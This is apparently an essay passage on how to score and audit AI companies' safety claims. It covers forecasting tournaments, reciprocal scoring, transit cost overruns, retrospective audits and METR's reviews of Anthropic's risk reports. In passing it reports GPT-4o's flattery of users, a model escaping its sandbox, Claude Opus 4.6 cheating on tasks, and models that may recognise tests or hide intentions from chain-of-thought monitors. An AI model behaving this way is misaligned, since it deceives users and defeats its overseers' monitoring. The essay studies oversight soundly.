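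Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about these risks is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. A question's wording can also matter more than who answers it. When the researchers asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, the answers fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but the tournament included no test of this.

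### Which way the forecasters missed

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems achieved.

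| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four results are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have been wrong about all of them. They don't reflect a general pessimism about technology, because both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be removing at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were.

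Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The most important finding for estimates of catastrophe was that forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risk. The scores therefore gave no reason to trust either the 1% or the 6% estimate over the other.

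Later panels also underestimated how well AI would do on tests. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most predicted it would happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, before the institute published the forecasts in July.

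In the same year the institute started a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, which it describes in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey began. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, before the survey closed, METR had measured a task length of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

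The forecasters erred in the opposite direction, however, by overestimating what people could do with AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete all three core tasks. The actual figure was 5.2%, compared with 6.6% of those without AI. Superforecasters had predicted 16% for the group with AI, and virologists 40%.

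As in the companies' own assessments, it was easy to underestimate test scores and overestimate the harm they implied. A regulator who raised every AI forecast because the benchmark forecasts had been too low would have made the forecasts of the laboratory trial less accurate, so corrections have to be based on past errors on the same kind of question.

### Scoring what a report implies about the near future

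Even if nobody can score a company's estimate of catastrophe, someone can score the nearer-term predictions that its report implies. A claim that safeguards are strong implies a prediction about how long outsiders will need to break them. A claim that a model lacks an ability implies a prediction about the next outside test, and a claim that misuse is rare implies one about the number of incidents.

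These forecasts produce larger penalties as well as earlier ones, because the probabilities are larger. If a company believes its safeguards have a 15% chance of failing within three months but says 5%, it raises its expected Brier penalty by 0.01. That is over 120 times the increase from saying 0.1% when it believes 1%. The fine per point of Brier penalty needed to offset a $100 million gain therefore falls from $1.2 trillion to $10 billion. If the gain is only $100,000, the fine falls to $10 million.

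However, the company can influence many of these outcomes without making its model any safer. It will find fewer incidents if it searches its logs less thoroughly, and it can delay an outside test by withholding access. Someone outside the company therefore has to count the incidents and commission the tests. How long safeguards last also depends on how hard people try to break them, so if they hold for three months, that may only mean that no skilled attacker tried.

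A company might also forecast the next ten tests perfectly and still be wrong about the largest claim, whether a model could cause a catastrophe, just as accurate participants in the tournament disagreed about extinction. Forecasts of medium-sized disasters would come closer to testing that claim. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Assuming that such an event happens, both groups gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031, so people could start to learn from this forecast within a few years.

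### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. The 2026 survey asked about the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. The median expert put the risk at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Giving both figures is more informative than giving a single average, because two people who agree on both may differ only about how fast AI will advance.

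Only one of the scenarios can happen, so the forecast for the other will never be scored. Nobody will therefore observe the fivefold difference between the two scenarios, which is what a government would most want to know when deciding whether to slow AI down.

Such a difference can also reflect the conditions that led to a policy rather than the policy's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster who believes that mandates save lives may still expect more deaths with a mandate than without one.

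The same could happen with AI releases. Suppose that half of all models are dangerous and have a 10% chance of causing a serious incident, while the rest have a 1% chance. Delaying a model for more safety work halves its risk, and companies delay 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others. Delayed models will cause incidents 4.5% of the time and other models 2.6% of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would give those two figures, and a careless reader would conclude from them that delays cause incidents.

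Conditional forecasts are more useful for committing people to an interpretation in advance. The median expert in the 2025 biosecurity study put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the laboratory test. Parry and colleagues also asked people how their estimates would change with different results from a future laboratory trial. The median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when people were asked to suppose that 25% of novices with AI and 5% of novices without it succeeded.

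A company could do the same before it tests a model, by publishing the risk it would assign after each possible result. Once the result came in, anyone could check whether the company kept to those figures. It could still change its mind, but it would have to explain why. This would test the company's consistency, but not whether 0.7% was the right number.

Conditional forecasts can also show how hard it would be for events to settle a dispute. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds the most. A single piece of news could move a sceptic to 20% only if it were about 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe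 as in one that was not. Few events before 2030 are likely to be that informative.

### Predicting what other people will say

Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that will never have a usable answer. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into groups and pays each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. If I expect the other group to be capable and hard-working, my best guess at its median is also my best guess at the truth.

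They tested this on 1,284 people in June 2021, using ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of the month. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy. Another, the reciprocal group, competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group knew that a random draw would decide its prizes. The reciprocal group was about as accurate as the group paid for accuracy, and both clearly beat the control group. On a broader measure that covered each person's whole range of estimates, the group paid for accuracy did slightly better than the reciprocal group.

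The method can fail if forecasters expect the others to be lazy or biased. In a contest to predict deaths from pandemics over the next century, everyone could say zero and share the prize. Two friends in different groups could also agree on their answers. Someone with a rare piece of information has a reason to ignore it if the other group won't have it. Karger and colleagues suggest anonymous membership, large teams and forecasters who value their reputations. Large teams help because they are more likely to find rare information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

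None of this protects against an error that everyone shares. Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament gave the AI results an average probability of 9.7%. A person rewarded for predicting their answers would have scored well by saying 9.7%, and badly by giving the results the high probability they deserved. The 2021 experiment could not reveal this weakness in long-range forecasts, because it used short-range questions of a kind superforecasters already answer well. If two groups of AI company employees predicted each other's risk estimates, a shared bias towards reassurance would not lower their scores. In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' views also gave lower estimates of every risk. This is hard to interpret, because they may have had better judgement or may just have been closer to the majority.

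Even a good prediction of a panel's answer is not the forecaster's own belief. The institute's expert panel had to predict what percentage of panellists in 2030 would describe AI progress as "rapid", but its report first presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why these differ. Someone might put the chance of rapid progress at 23%, and expect 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 20% to say so if it doesn't. That person's best prediction of the panel is

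0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The institute corrected the wording. It defended asking about the panel because the answer can be scored in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. Titotal suggests asking both questions, which is slightly less simple but keeps the forecaster's belief separate from the score.

### One vague sentence as three forecasts

Suppose an AI company makes a familiar kind of claim: "Our safeguards make it unlikely that this model will give novices meaningful help with biological weapons." Companies usually support such claims with benchmarks, attempts to break the safeguards and trials with human participants, according to *AI and Biological Risk*. But no later event could clearly prove this claim wrong, because the company has not defined "unlikely" or "meaningful". The company could publish these forecasts alongside the claim.

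| Forecast | Stated probability | Penalty if it happens (Brier; nats) | Penalty if it does not (Brier; nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 90 days of release, at least one of five named outside teams finds a single method that makes the model answer 8 of 10 forbidden questions, which a third party has kept secret | 15% | 0.72; 1.90 | 0.02; 0.16 |
| In the next randomised laboratory trial by a named independent group, the success rate of novices with the model is at least 10 percentage points higher than that of novices without it | 10% | 0.81; 2.30 | 0.01; 0.11 |
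| Within 12 months, the company or a public authority confirms that a user got past the safeguards and obtained forbidden help with a dangerous pathogen | 3% | 0.94; 3.51 | 0.001; 0.03 |

Forecasts need careful wording. The 2026 survey asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after it closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them. In the example, the company should also state how its forecast will be scored if nobody runs the laboratory trial. Otherwise it could avoid a bad score by refusing to cooperate.

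Three results would show very little about one company. If ten companies each published four reports a year with three such forecasts, they would produce 120 forecasts a year, though forecasts about similar models would tend to fail together. Outside forecasters could use public information to give their own probabilities for the same events. The companies know more about their models, so they should get better scores. If a company regularly did worse than the outsiders because its probabilities were too low, bad luck would become a less plausible explanation over time.

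## Retrospective audits: checking old claims against what happened

A company that began publishing forecasts like these today would have no record to judge for at least a year. But AI companies have been making safety claims for years, and many of those claims are old enough to check. A retrospective audit systematically compares past claims with what later happened. The auditor has to choose which claims to check before knowing how they turned out, so that the sample isn't limited to the mistakes a critic would pick or the successes the company would pick.

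Audits can be used to judge the people who made old estimates and to correct the next one. An error can matter for the correction even when nobody deserves blame for it. According to Pedestrian Observations' *Do Costs Run Over or Are They Underestimated?*, a post on a transit blog, the cost of Stockholm's metro expansion rose from 22.5 billion kronor in 2013 to 31.8 billion at constant prices. Tighter safety rules required an extra service tunnel, a court ruling slowed the digging, and the excavated rock was reclassified from useful material to waste. It would be unfair to blame the engineers of 2013 for not foreseeing all this. But anyone estimating the next metro should count the whole 41% increase, because the rules could change during that project too.

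### From past errors to a new budget

Reference class forecasting is the standard way to use an audit's results to correct new forecasts. Flyvbjerg developed it for transport projects from Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy.

1. Choose a reference class, a set of similar past projects.
2. Work out how far each project's final cost exceeded the estimate made at the stage the new project has now reached.
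3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
4. Decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, and add the percentage (the "uplift") that would have covered that share of past projects.

Suppose planners estimate that a new tram line will cost £200 million, and that ten similar lines had overruns of −5, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 130%. The median overrun is 35%, so a budget of £270 million should have about an even chance of being enough. Eight of the ten lines had overruns of 60% or less, so an 80% chance requires £320 million. A ministry that is building many lines should also look at the average overrun, which is 42%. If it budgets for the median overrun on every line, it will probably spend more than its total budget, because the worst projects will exceed their budgets by more than the best ones come in under.

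The method works on both sincere and strategic bias because it doesn't require knowing why the old estimates were wrong. But strategic estimators can adjust to it. If promoters know that the ministry will add 35%, they can submit £148 million for a line they expect to cost £200 million, and the uplift will only bring the figure back to about £200 million.

Choosing the class can also introduce bias. If someone persuades the ministry to exclude the line with the 130% overrun as a special case, the average overrun falls from 42% to 32%. Promoters can nearly always find such an argument, just as the late students had a different excuse for each delay.

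### Britain and Norway

In 2003 the British Treasury told departments to add explicit allowances for optimism bias, and in 2004 the Department for Transport published uplifts that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI had derived from past projects. Rail planners were to add 40% to their cost estimates for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. For roads, the figures were 15% and 32%.

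It is hard to tell how much this helped. The Edinburgh tram was one of the first projects to receive such a forecast. It later had a budget of £545 million but cost £776 million, for a shorter line than planned. One overrun proves little, since even a budget with an 80% chance of being enough should fall short one time in five. A more general weakness is that the Treasury let project teams reduce the uplift as they dealt with the causes of past overruns. For unusual civil engineering projects, the uplift could fall from 66% to 6%. That is reasonable if the team has dealt with those causes, but a team that wants approval has a motive to believe it has.

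Since 2000, Norway's finance ministry has hired outside consultants to make their own cost estimate for each large state project before parliament votes on the money. Parliament usually approves a sum that should be enough 85% of the time. The agency in charge has to aim for a lower figure that has about an even chance of being enough, and it needs permission to spend the difference.

Knut Samset and Gro Holst Volden, who study the scheme, reported that about 80% of the first 40 completed projects stayed within the approved sum. That is about 32 projects, close to the 34 expected if the budgets had been perfectly calibrated. This is better evidence than Britain's, but Norway may have had less overrun to fix. James Odeck found that Norwegian roads built between 1992 and 1995, before the scheme began, overran by only 7.9% on average, although most were small projects. The consultants also check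 the budget late in the planning, so earlier cost growth does not count as an overrun.

### Did an audit fix American light rail?

*Urban rail transit projects*, a 1990 report by Don Pickrell for the US Department of Transportation, compared forecasts with results for ten projects in nine urban areas between 1971 and 1987. The projects included metros in Washington and Atlanta, light rail in Portland and Sacramento, and an automated people mover in Detroit. On average, construction costs were 62% higher than forecast, operating costs were 130% higher, and ridership was 47% lower, according to Hawaii Free Press. Pickrell suggested that better forecasts might have led officials to choose other projects.

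Simon's *Let's Make Forecast and Actual Comparisons Fair* quotes the transit industry's association as strongly questioning the motives behind the report. But according to Pedestrian Observations, overruns on American light rail later fell to an average of zero.

The government's own studies are less positive. In 2003, the Federal Transit Administration (FTA), which helps pay for new lines, studied 19 later projects. FTA's *Contractor Performance Assessment Report* (2007) describes their forecasts as better than those of 1990, but with "considerable room for improvement". The 19 projects were not all light rail, so both accounts could be right. FTA's *Predicted vs Actual Impacts of CIG Projects 2020* (2021) credits the agency and local sponsors with applying many lessons from its three earlier studies, but the agency is not a neutral judge of its own programme.

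There are several other possible reasons for the improvement.

- **A later starting point.** Hawaii Free Press, in an article critical of rail, attributes part of the improvement to a change in how FTA defines an overrun. If a city chooses a line at an estimated $100 million, signs the federal grant at $140 million and finishes at $147 million, the overrun is 47% from the first figure but only 5% from the second.
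- **Missing projects.** The same article complains that FTA had not yet studied some projects with huge overruns, such as Honolulu's.
- **Experience.** Pickrell's ten projects were the first that the federal programme completed, so planners might have improved without an audit.
- **Bigger budgets.** Pedestrian Observations notes that the actual cost of American light rail soared while the overruns disappeared. An agency can stay within budget by asking for more money at the start.

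Ridership has a separate explanation. Litman (2013), in *Positive Reports on New Transit System Performance*, points out that the older projects opened while demand for transit was declining, and cites newer research finding that recent services generally outperformed predictions. FTA also began grading the contractors who prepare forecasts, which gave them a reason to be accurate. But its first report on them came out in 2007, too late to explain an improvement FTA had found in 2003.

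The audit may well have helped, but a comparison of before and after cannot show by how much. In later work, FTA could not determine what had caused the major forecasting errors because planners had not kept adequate documentation. It now requires a before-and-after study for every project that receives a full federal grant agreement. AI companies could avoid the same problem by archiving the assumptions behind each safety claim when they make it.

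### Fixing the claim in advance

Medical trials can report fewer successes when researchers have to declare in advance what they will measure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. The later trials had all declared their main outcome in a public registry beforehand.

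Without such a declaration, researchers can measure many things and present the most favourable result as the one they were looking for. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure. With ten unrelated measures, it has about a 40% chance of appearing to help on at least one.

About half of the later trials reported a benefit on some outcome other than the main one, so some of them might have counted as successes before registration. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved by 2000, which made it harder for a new drug to do better.

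A registry also has little effect if nobody reads it. Ben Goldacre's COMPare project checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals in 2015 and 2016 and found that only nine had reported their outcomes exactly as declared.

An auditor who is free to interpret an old AI safety claim after the event can make it look right or wrong. For example, Anthropic has changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Its February 2026 risk report concluded that its models could not significantly help groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the July version of its policy, a model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for scarce, world-leading experts, and the weapon need only be about as damaging as COVID-19. The July threshold requires a more capable model but a less damaging weapon, so a model could cross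 one threshold and not the other. An auditor therefore has to grade the February claim by February's wording. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, so auditors will often need to check which wording applied.

### What AI companies review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to look back at three things in each risk report. It must describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report and explain what they mean for the level of risk. It must discuss decisions to use important new models internally between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. It must also list changes to its safety goals and any goals it failed to meet.

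None of this requires Anthropic to check whether its earlier conclusions about risk were right. The company has to consider the implications if a safeguard turns out to differ from its description, but not if the safeguards worked as described and the reasoning was wrong. The policy also provides for a third-party review about once a year, but that review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

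Anthropic has nevertheless revised at least one old verdict. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test the models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms. Nobody noticed because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious conversations. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and the model marked 1,197 as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards.

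In August 2026 Anthropic revised its February rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", although no attack had happened. The February estimate had relied on safeguards that were partly switched off. An audit can therefore catch some errors in estimates of rare disasters long before a disaster occurs, by checking the facts the estimates depend on, such as whether safeguards are switched on.

In the same August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This was a new estimate for a new period, not a correction, so it doesn't show whether the February estimate was right when Anthropic made it.

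Anthropic treats its safety goals more like registered trials. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of former goals, with their target dates and outcomes. In February 2026, for instance, the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways past its filters that would match everyone in its public bug bounty programme combined. It expressed "moderate confidence" and announced success on 6 October. Anthropic also moved the target date for the first phase of its "moonshot" security research from 15 May to 30 September 2026, explaining that it had given priority to other security work. An auditor should count that as a miss, because the company chose the original date before it knew how the work would go.

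OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done less of this. The 2025 versions of their safety frameworks set out no routine for grading earlier conclusions. OpenAI has published candid accounts of particular failures. In April 2025, for example, it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and later admitted that some testers had felt something was slightly off and that it had launched the update anyway. Its account of the model that escaped its sandbox in 2026 is similar. But OpenAI wrote both accounts after the failures had come to light, and a company that looks back only after failures will not learn how often its other claims were right.

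Outsiders can also recheck old claims. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", roughly the threshold its policy sets for dramatic acceleration. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the report was less certain, and that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it, as she argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

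METR could dispute Anthropic's claim about speed because it included a number, but nobody can dispute a rating of "low" in the same way. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi (2026) observes that "very low", "low" and "medium" risk seem to have no strict definitions. In February, Anthropic rated some individual risks "very low" and then rated its priority risks "low" overall. If "low" can include "very low", it is unclear how much changed in August.

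### Warnings that prevent what they predict

An audit can punish people for useful warnings. Suppose a safety team gives ten flaws a 50% chance each of causing an incident within a year, and all ten estimates are correct. The company completely fixes eight of the flaws, and one of the other two causes an incident. An auditor who counts incidents but ignores the fixes will find that events given a 50% chance happened 10% of the time, and will conclude that the team exaggerates. If the company then discounts the team's warnings, the audit has made the company less safe.

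The auditor can do better by separating the flaws the company fixed from those it left alone, but the unfixed flaws are unlikely to be typical because companies tend to ignore the warnings they find least convincing. A better check is to test the fixed flaws on a copy of the old system, as OpenAI did when it replayed earlier situations with its new safeguards.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2024), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, show that the problem goes deeper. When people act on a forecast and the forecaster is unsure how they will react, the most accurate forecast can be biased. In their model, the outcome is

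y = θ + a + ε

where θ is what the forecaster expects if nobody acts, *a* is the effect of the action that the forecast prompts, and ε is chance. The forecaster wants only to minimize the average squared error.

Suppose a company will have ten misuse incidents next quarter if it does nothing. Management ignores the forecast half the time, and the other half it acts on the forecast and prevents two incidents for every one predicted.

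| Forecast | Incidents if management ignores it | Incidents if management acts | Average incidents | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 20 |

A forecast of five is right on average but always misses by five, while a forecast of four is too low on average but has a smaller squared error. This is because a stronger warning, if it provokes any reaction, provokes a stronger one, which makes the outcome harder to predict. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy therefore does best by toning the warning down, and an auditor would find a steady bias towards reassurance in their forecasts.

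The bias disappears if the forecaster knows exactly how management will react. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu offer their model as one possible explanation for why the US Federal Reserve's staff forecasts of inflation have been biased for long periods, first in one direction and then in the other. The model suggests that auditors should ask forecasters for two numbers, one that assumes no response and one that assumes a stated response, and grade whichever applies.

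### Short records and vague answers

A safety assessment of a 2024 AI model may be a poor guide to a 2026 model, whereas a railway estimate from 1990 is still somewhat useful for judging a railway today. If Anthropic publishes two to four risk reports a year, each with four main verdicts, there will be eight to sixteen verdicts a year to check, and the models, the tests and the policy may all have changed before anyone has checked the first batch. Evaluators could try to raise new test scores to allow for past elicitation gaps, but those gaps vary too widely.

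An auditor can learn more by sorting errors by cause than by model, because some causes can persist from one model to the next. For example, a company may change how it tests biological knowledge every year but still assume that its filters are switched on.

Audits also give authors a reason to make fewer checkable claims. A company that fears bad grades could replace "fewer than five confirmed incidents" with "limited misuse" without changing its estimates. To discourage this, an auditor can publish the share of each company's claims that were too vague to grade. A regulator or large customer could go further and count vague claims as failures, although that would be harsh where nobody yet knows how to be precise.

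### An audit of ten claims

A small audit could start with all the system cards and risk reports that one company published in a given year, at least a year before the audit. One auditor lists every statement, reassuring or alarming, that later evidence could contradict, and draws ten at random. If the auditor instead chose claims that had attracted attention, most would probably have turned out wrong.

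A second person, who has not looked up any outcomes, restates each claim in a fixed form that specifies which model it concerns, what the model could or could not do, under what conditions, by what date and with what probability. If the original only has a word such as "unlikely", this person converts it to a probability using a scale set in advance. The company can object to the restatements at this stage, but nobody may change them afterward.

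A third person collects the evidence. This person receives only a neutral question, such as how many of the forbidden requests a model answered, and not the company's claim, so that they don't search harder for some answers than for others. The graders then see the claim and the evidence as two descriptions in random order, without being told which came from the company. They say which describes the more dangerous situation, or whether the two are about the same. Some graders will recognise a famous case anyway, and they should record when they do.

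Four of Anthropic's statements show what the grades might look like, though a real audit would choose them at random.

| Original claim | Later evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026: the weapons risk is "very low" | Filters had been off for contractors, and Anthropic changed the rating to "low" | Too reassuring |
| February 2026: the new method of attacking its own filters will be ready by January 2027 ("moderate confidence") | Anthropic reported success in October 2026 | Met |
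| The first phase of the moonshot research will be finished by 15 May 2026 | Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September | Missed |
| August 2026: AI has not yet doubled the speed of research | METR thinks the threshold had plausibly been crossed | Unresolved |

An audit of ten claims can show whether the method works, but it is too small to measure a bias. If a company's errors are equally likely to be too reassuring or too alarming, there is a 5.5% chance that at least eight out of ten will be too reassuring. If 70% of its errors are too reassuring, an audit with ten errors has only a 38% chance of finding eight or more that are. Ten claims will also produce fewer than ten errors, because some will be about right and others will be impossible to grade. An audit needs about 40 errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a 70% bias. If four claims in ten produce an error,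 that requires about 100 claims, which would probably mean combining several companies or several years.

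## Adversarial review: critics who see the evidence

In an adversarial review, people assigned to find flaws in a claim get access to the evidence behind it. They can check the reasoning behind a safety claim as soon as a company writes it down, whereas retrospective audits have to wait for outcomes.

Suppose a company reports that its filters stop 99% of requests for help with weapons. An adversarial reviewer would ask for the list of requests, recount the failures, and object wherever the evidence seemed weak. A peer reviewer would usually read the finished paper, judge whether to publish it, and trust the data. A red team, a group hired to attack a system, would try to get forbidden answers past the filters. Even if it succeeded, it would not learn whether the company had left the hardest requests out of its calculation. A devil's advocate would be assigned to argue that the filters fail.

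### Dissenters who mean it

Experiments suggest that devil's advocates are a poor substitute for people who really disagree, though organisations like them because they are easy to appoint and cause little ill feeling. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which one member played devil's advocate, using three versions of the role. The sincere dissenters led people to more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did. In a companion study, Nemeth and colleagues found that hearing a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for the view they already held. Perhaps answering an objection they know to be an exercise makes groups feel they have dealt with the matter.

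Assigned dissent still seems better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy generally led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found that it also made groups less likely to look only for information that supported their first choice, although real disagreement worked better.

The experiments used short tasks in small groups, and groups that have more ideas don't necessarily reach the right answer. Still, the results give a company a reason to look for reviewers who doubt its conclusion instead of asking a colleague to pretend to doubt it.

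### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Besides testing models, METR reviews Anthropic's written arguments. It published three such reviews between October 2025 and May 2026. Two were about the risk of sabotage, in which a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting its successor's training data. The third was about models that automate research.

| Review | What Anthropic shared | Main objections | Verdict |
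|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, an internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist and follow-up questions, one staff interview | The models might hide bad intentions without any visible reasoning, and might recognise tests | Agrees that the risk is very low |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Tests of the model's intentions may miss problems, and little evidence limits what it can do | Agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible |
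| May 2026: automated research, in the February 2026 risk report | Non-public supplement with an internal review, survey questions and details of follow-ups | The survey proves little, and the argument ignores partial automation | Agrees that the risk is very low, but finds the report's support for this inadequate |

According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company wrote the first of these documents as practice for obligations it might later take on. METR's review of it produced the best example so far of outside questions exposing an error. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. Several concerned the chain of thought, the notes a model writes while working through a problem. Monitors read these notes for signs of bad intentions, so a company should avoid penalising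 a model for what it writes there, or the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts and keep misbehaving.

Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the notes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction weakened Anthropic's case, so it is hard to dismiss as public relations.

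The correction did not solve the underlying problem. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that the notes had still been leaking into reward calculations during training. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its estimates of the share of training episodes affected, including 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that it had previously believed it had removed almost all the leaks, but then found more.

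For the second review, METR could draw on its own tests as well as Anthropic's. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* counts 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though METR had not checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6's intentions had missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected it had missed other things. METR also thought the model could probably recognise many of the tests as artificial. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

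Anthropic settled some objections by answering them privately. In one answer, it told METR that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at such sabotage than the published score suggested. This slightly eased METR's concern about the model, but it also made METR slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

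Anthropic revised the report within three weeks of METR starting work, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR's two main complaints remained, but neither led it to reject the conclusion.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

In the third review, METR accepted a conclusion of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report but found that the report had failed to establish it. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of the relevant abilities had become too easy to rule anything out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

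METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains what was wrong with the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. Sixteen "unlikely" answers could not show that the chance was very low, even if all 16 people were perfectly calibrated. METR doubted their calibration because its own experiments had found that software developers misjudge how AI affects their work.

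The form also stated that employees' answers would help rule a higher danger level in or out. A heading over the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought both the statement and the heading might nudge people towards reassuring answers.

At first, 11 of the 16 participants gave the reassuring answer, three said that replacing a researcher was likely within three months, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the last five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

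Following up only one kind of answer can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose anyone asked to reconsider has a 20% chance of switching to the opposite answer. Asking all 16 people would raise the number of worrying answers from five to about six on average, because about one of the five and two of the other eleven would switch. Asking only the five would lower it to four. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pushed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

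METR also learned that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this employee had clearly been answering a different question, and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have said that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one had not given a direct answer.

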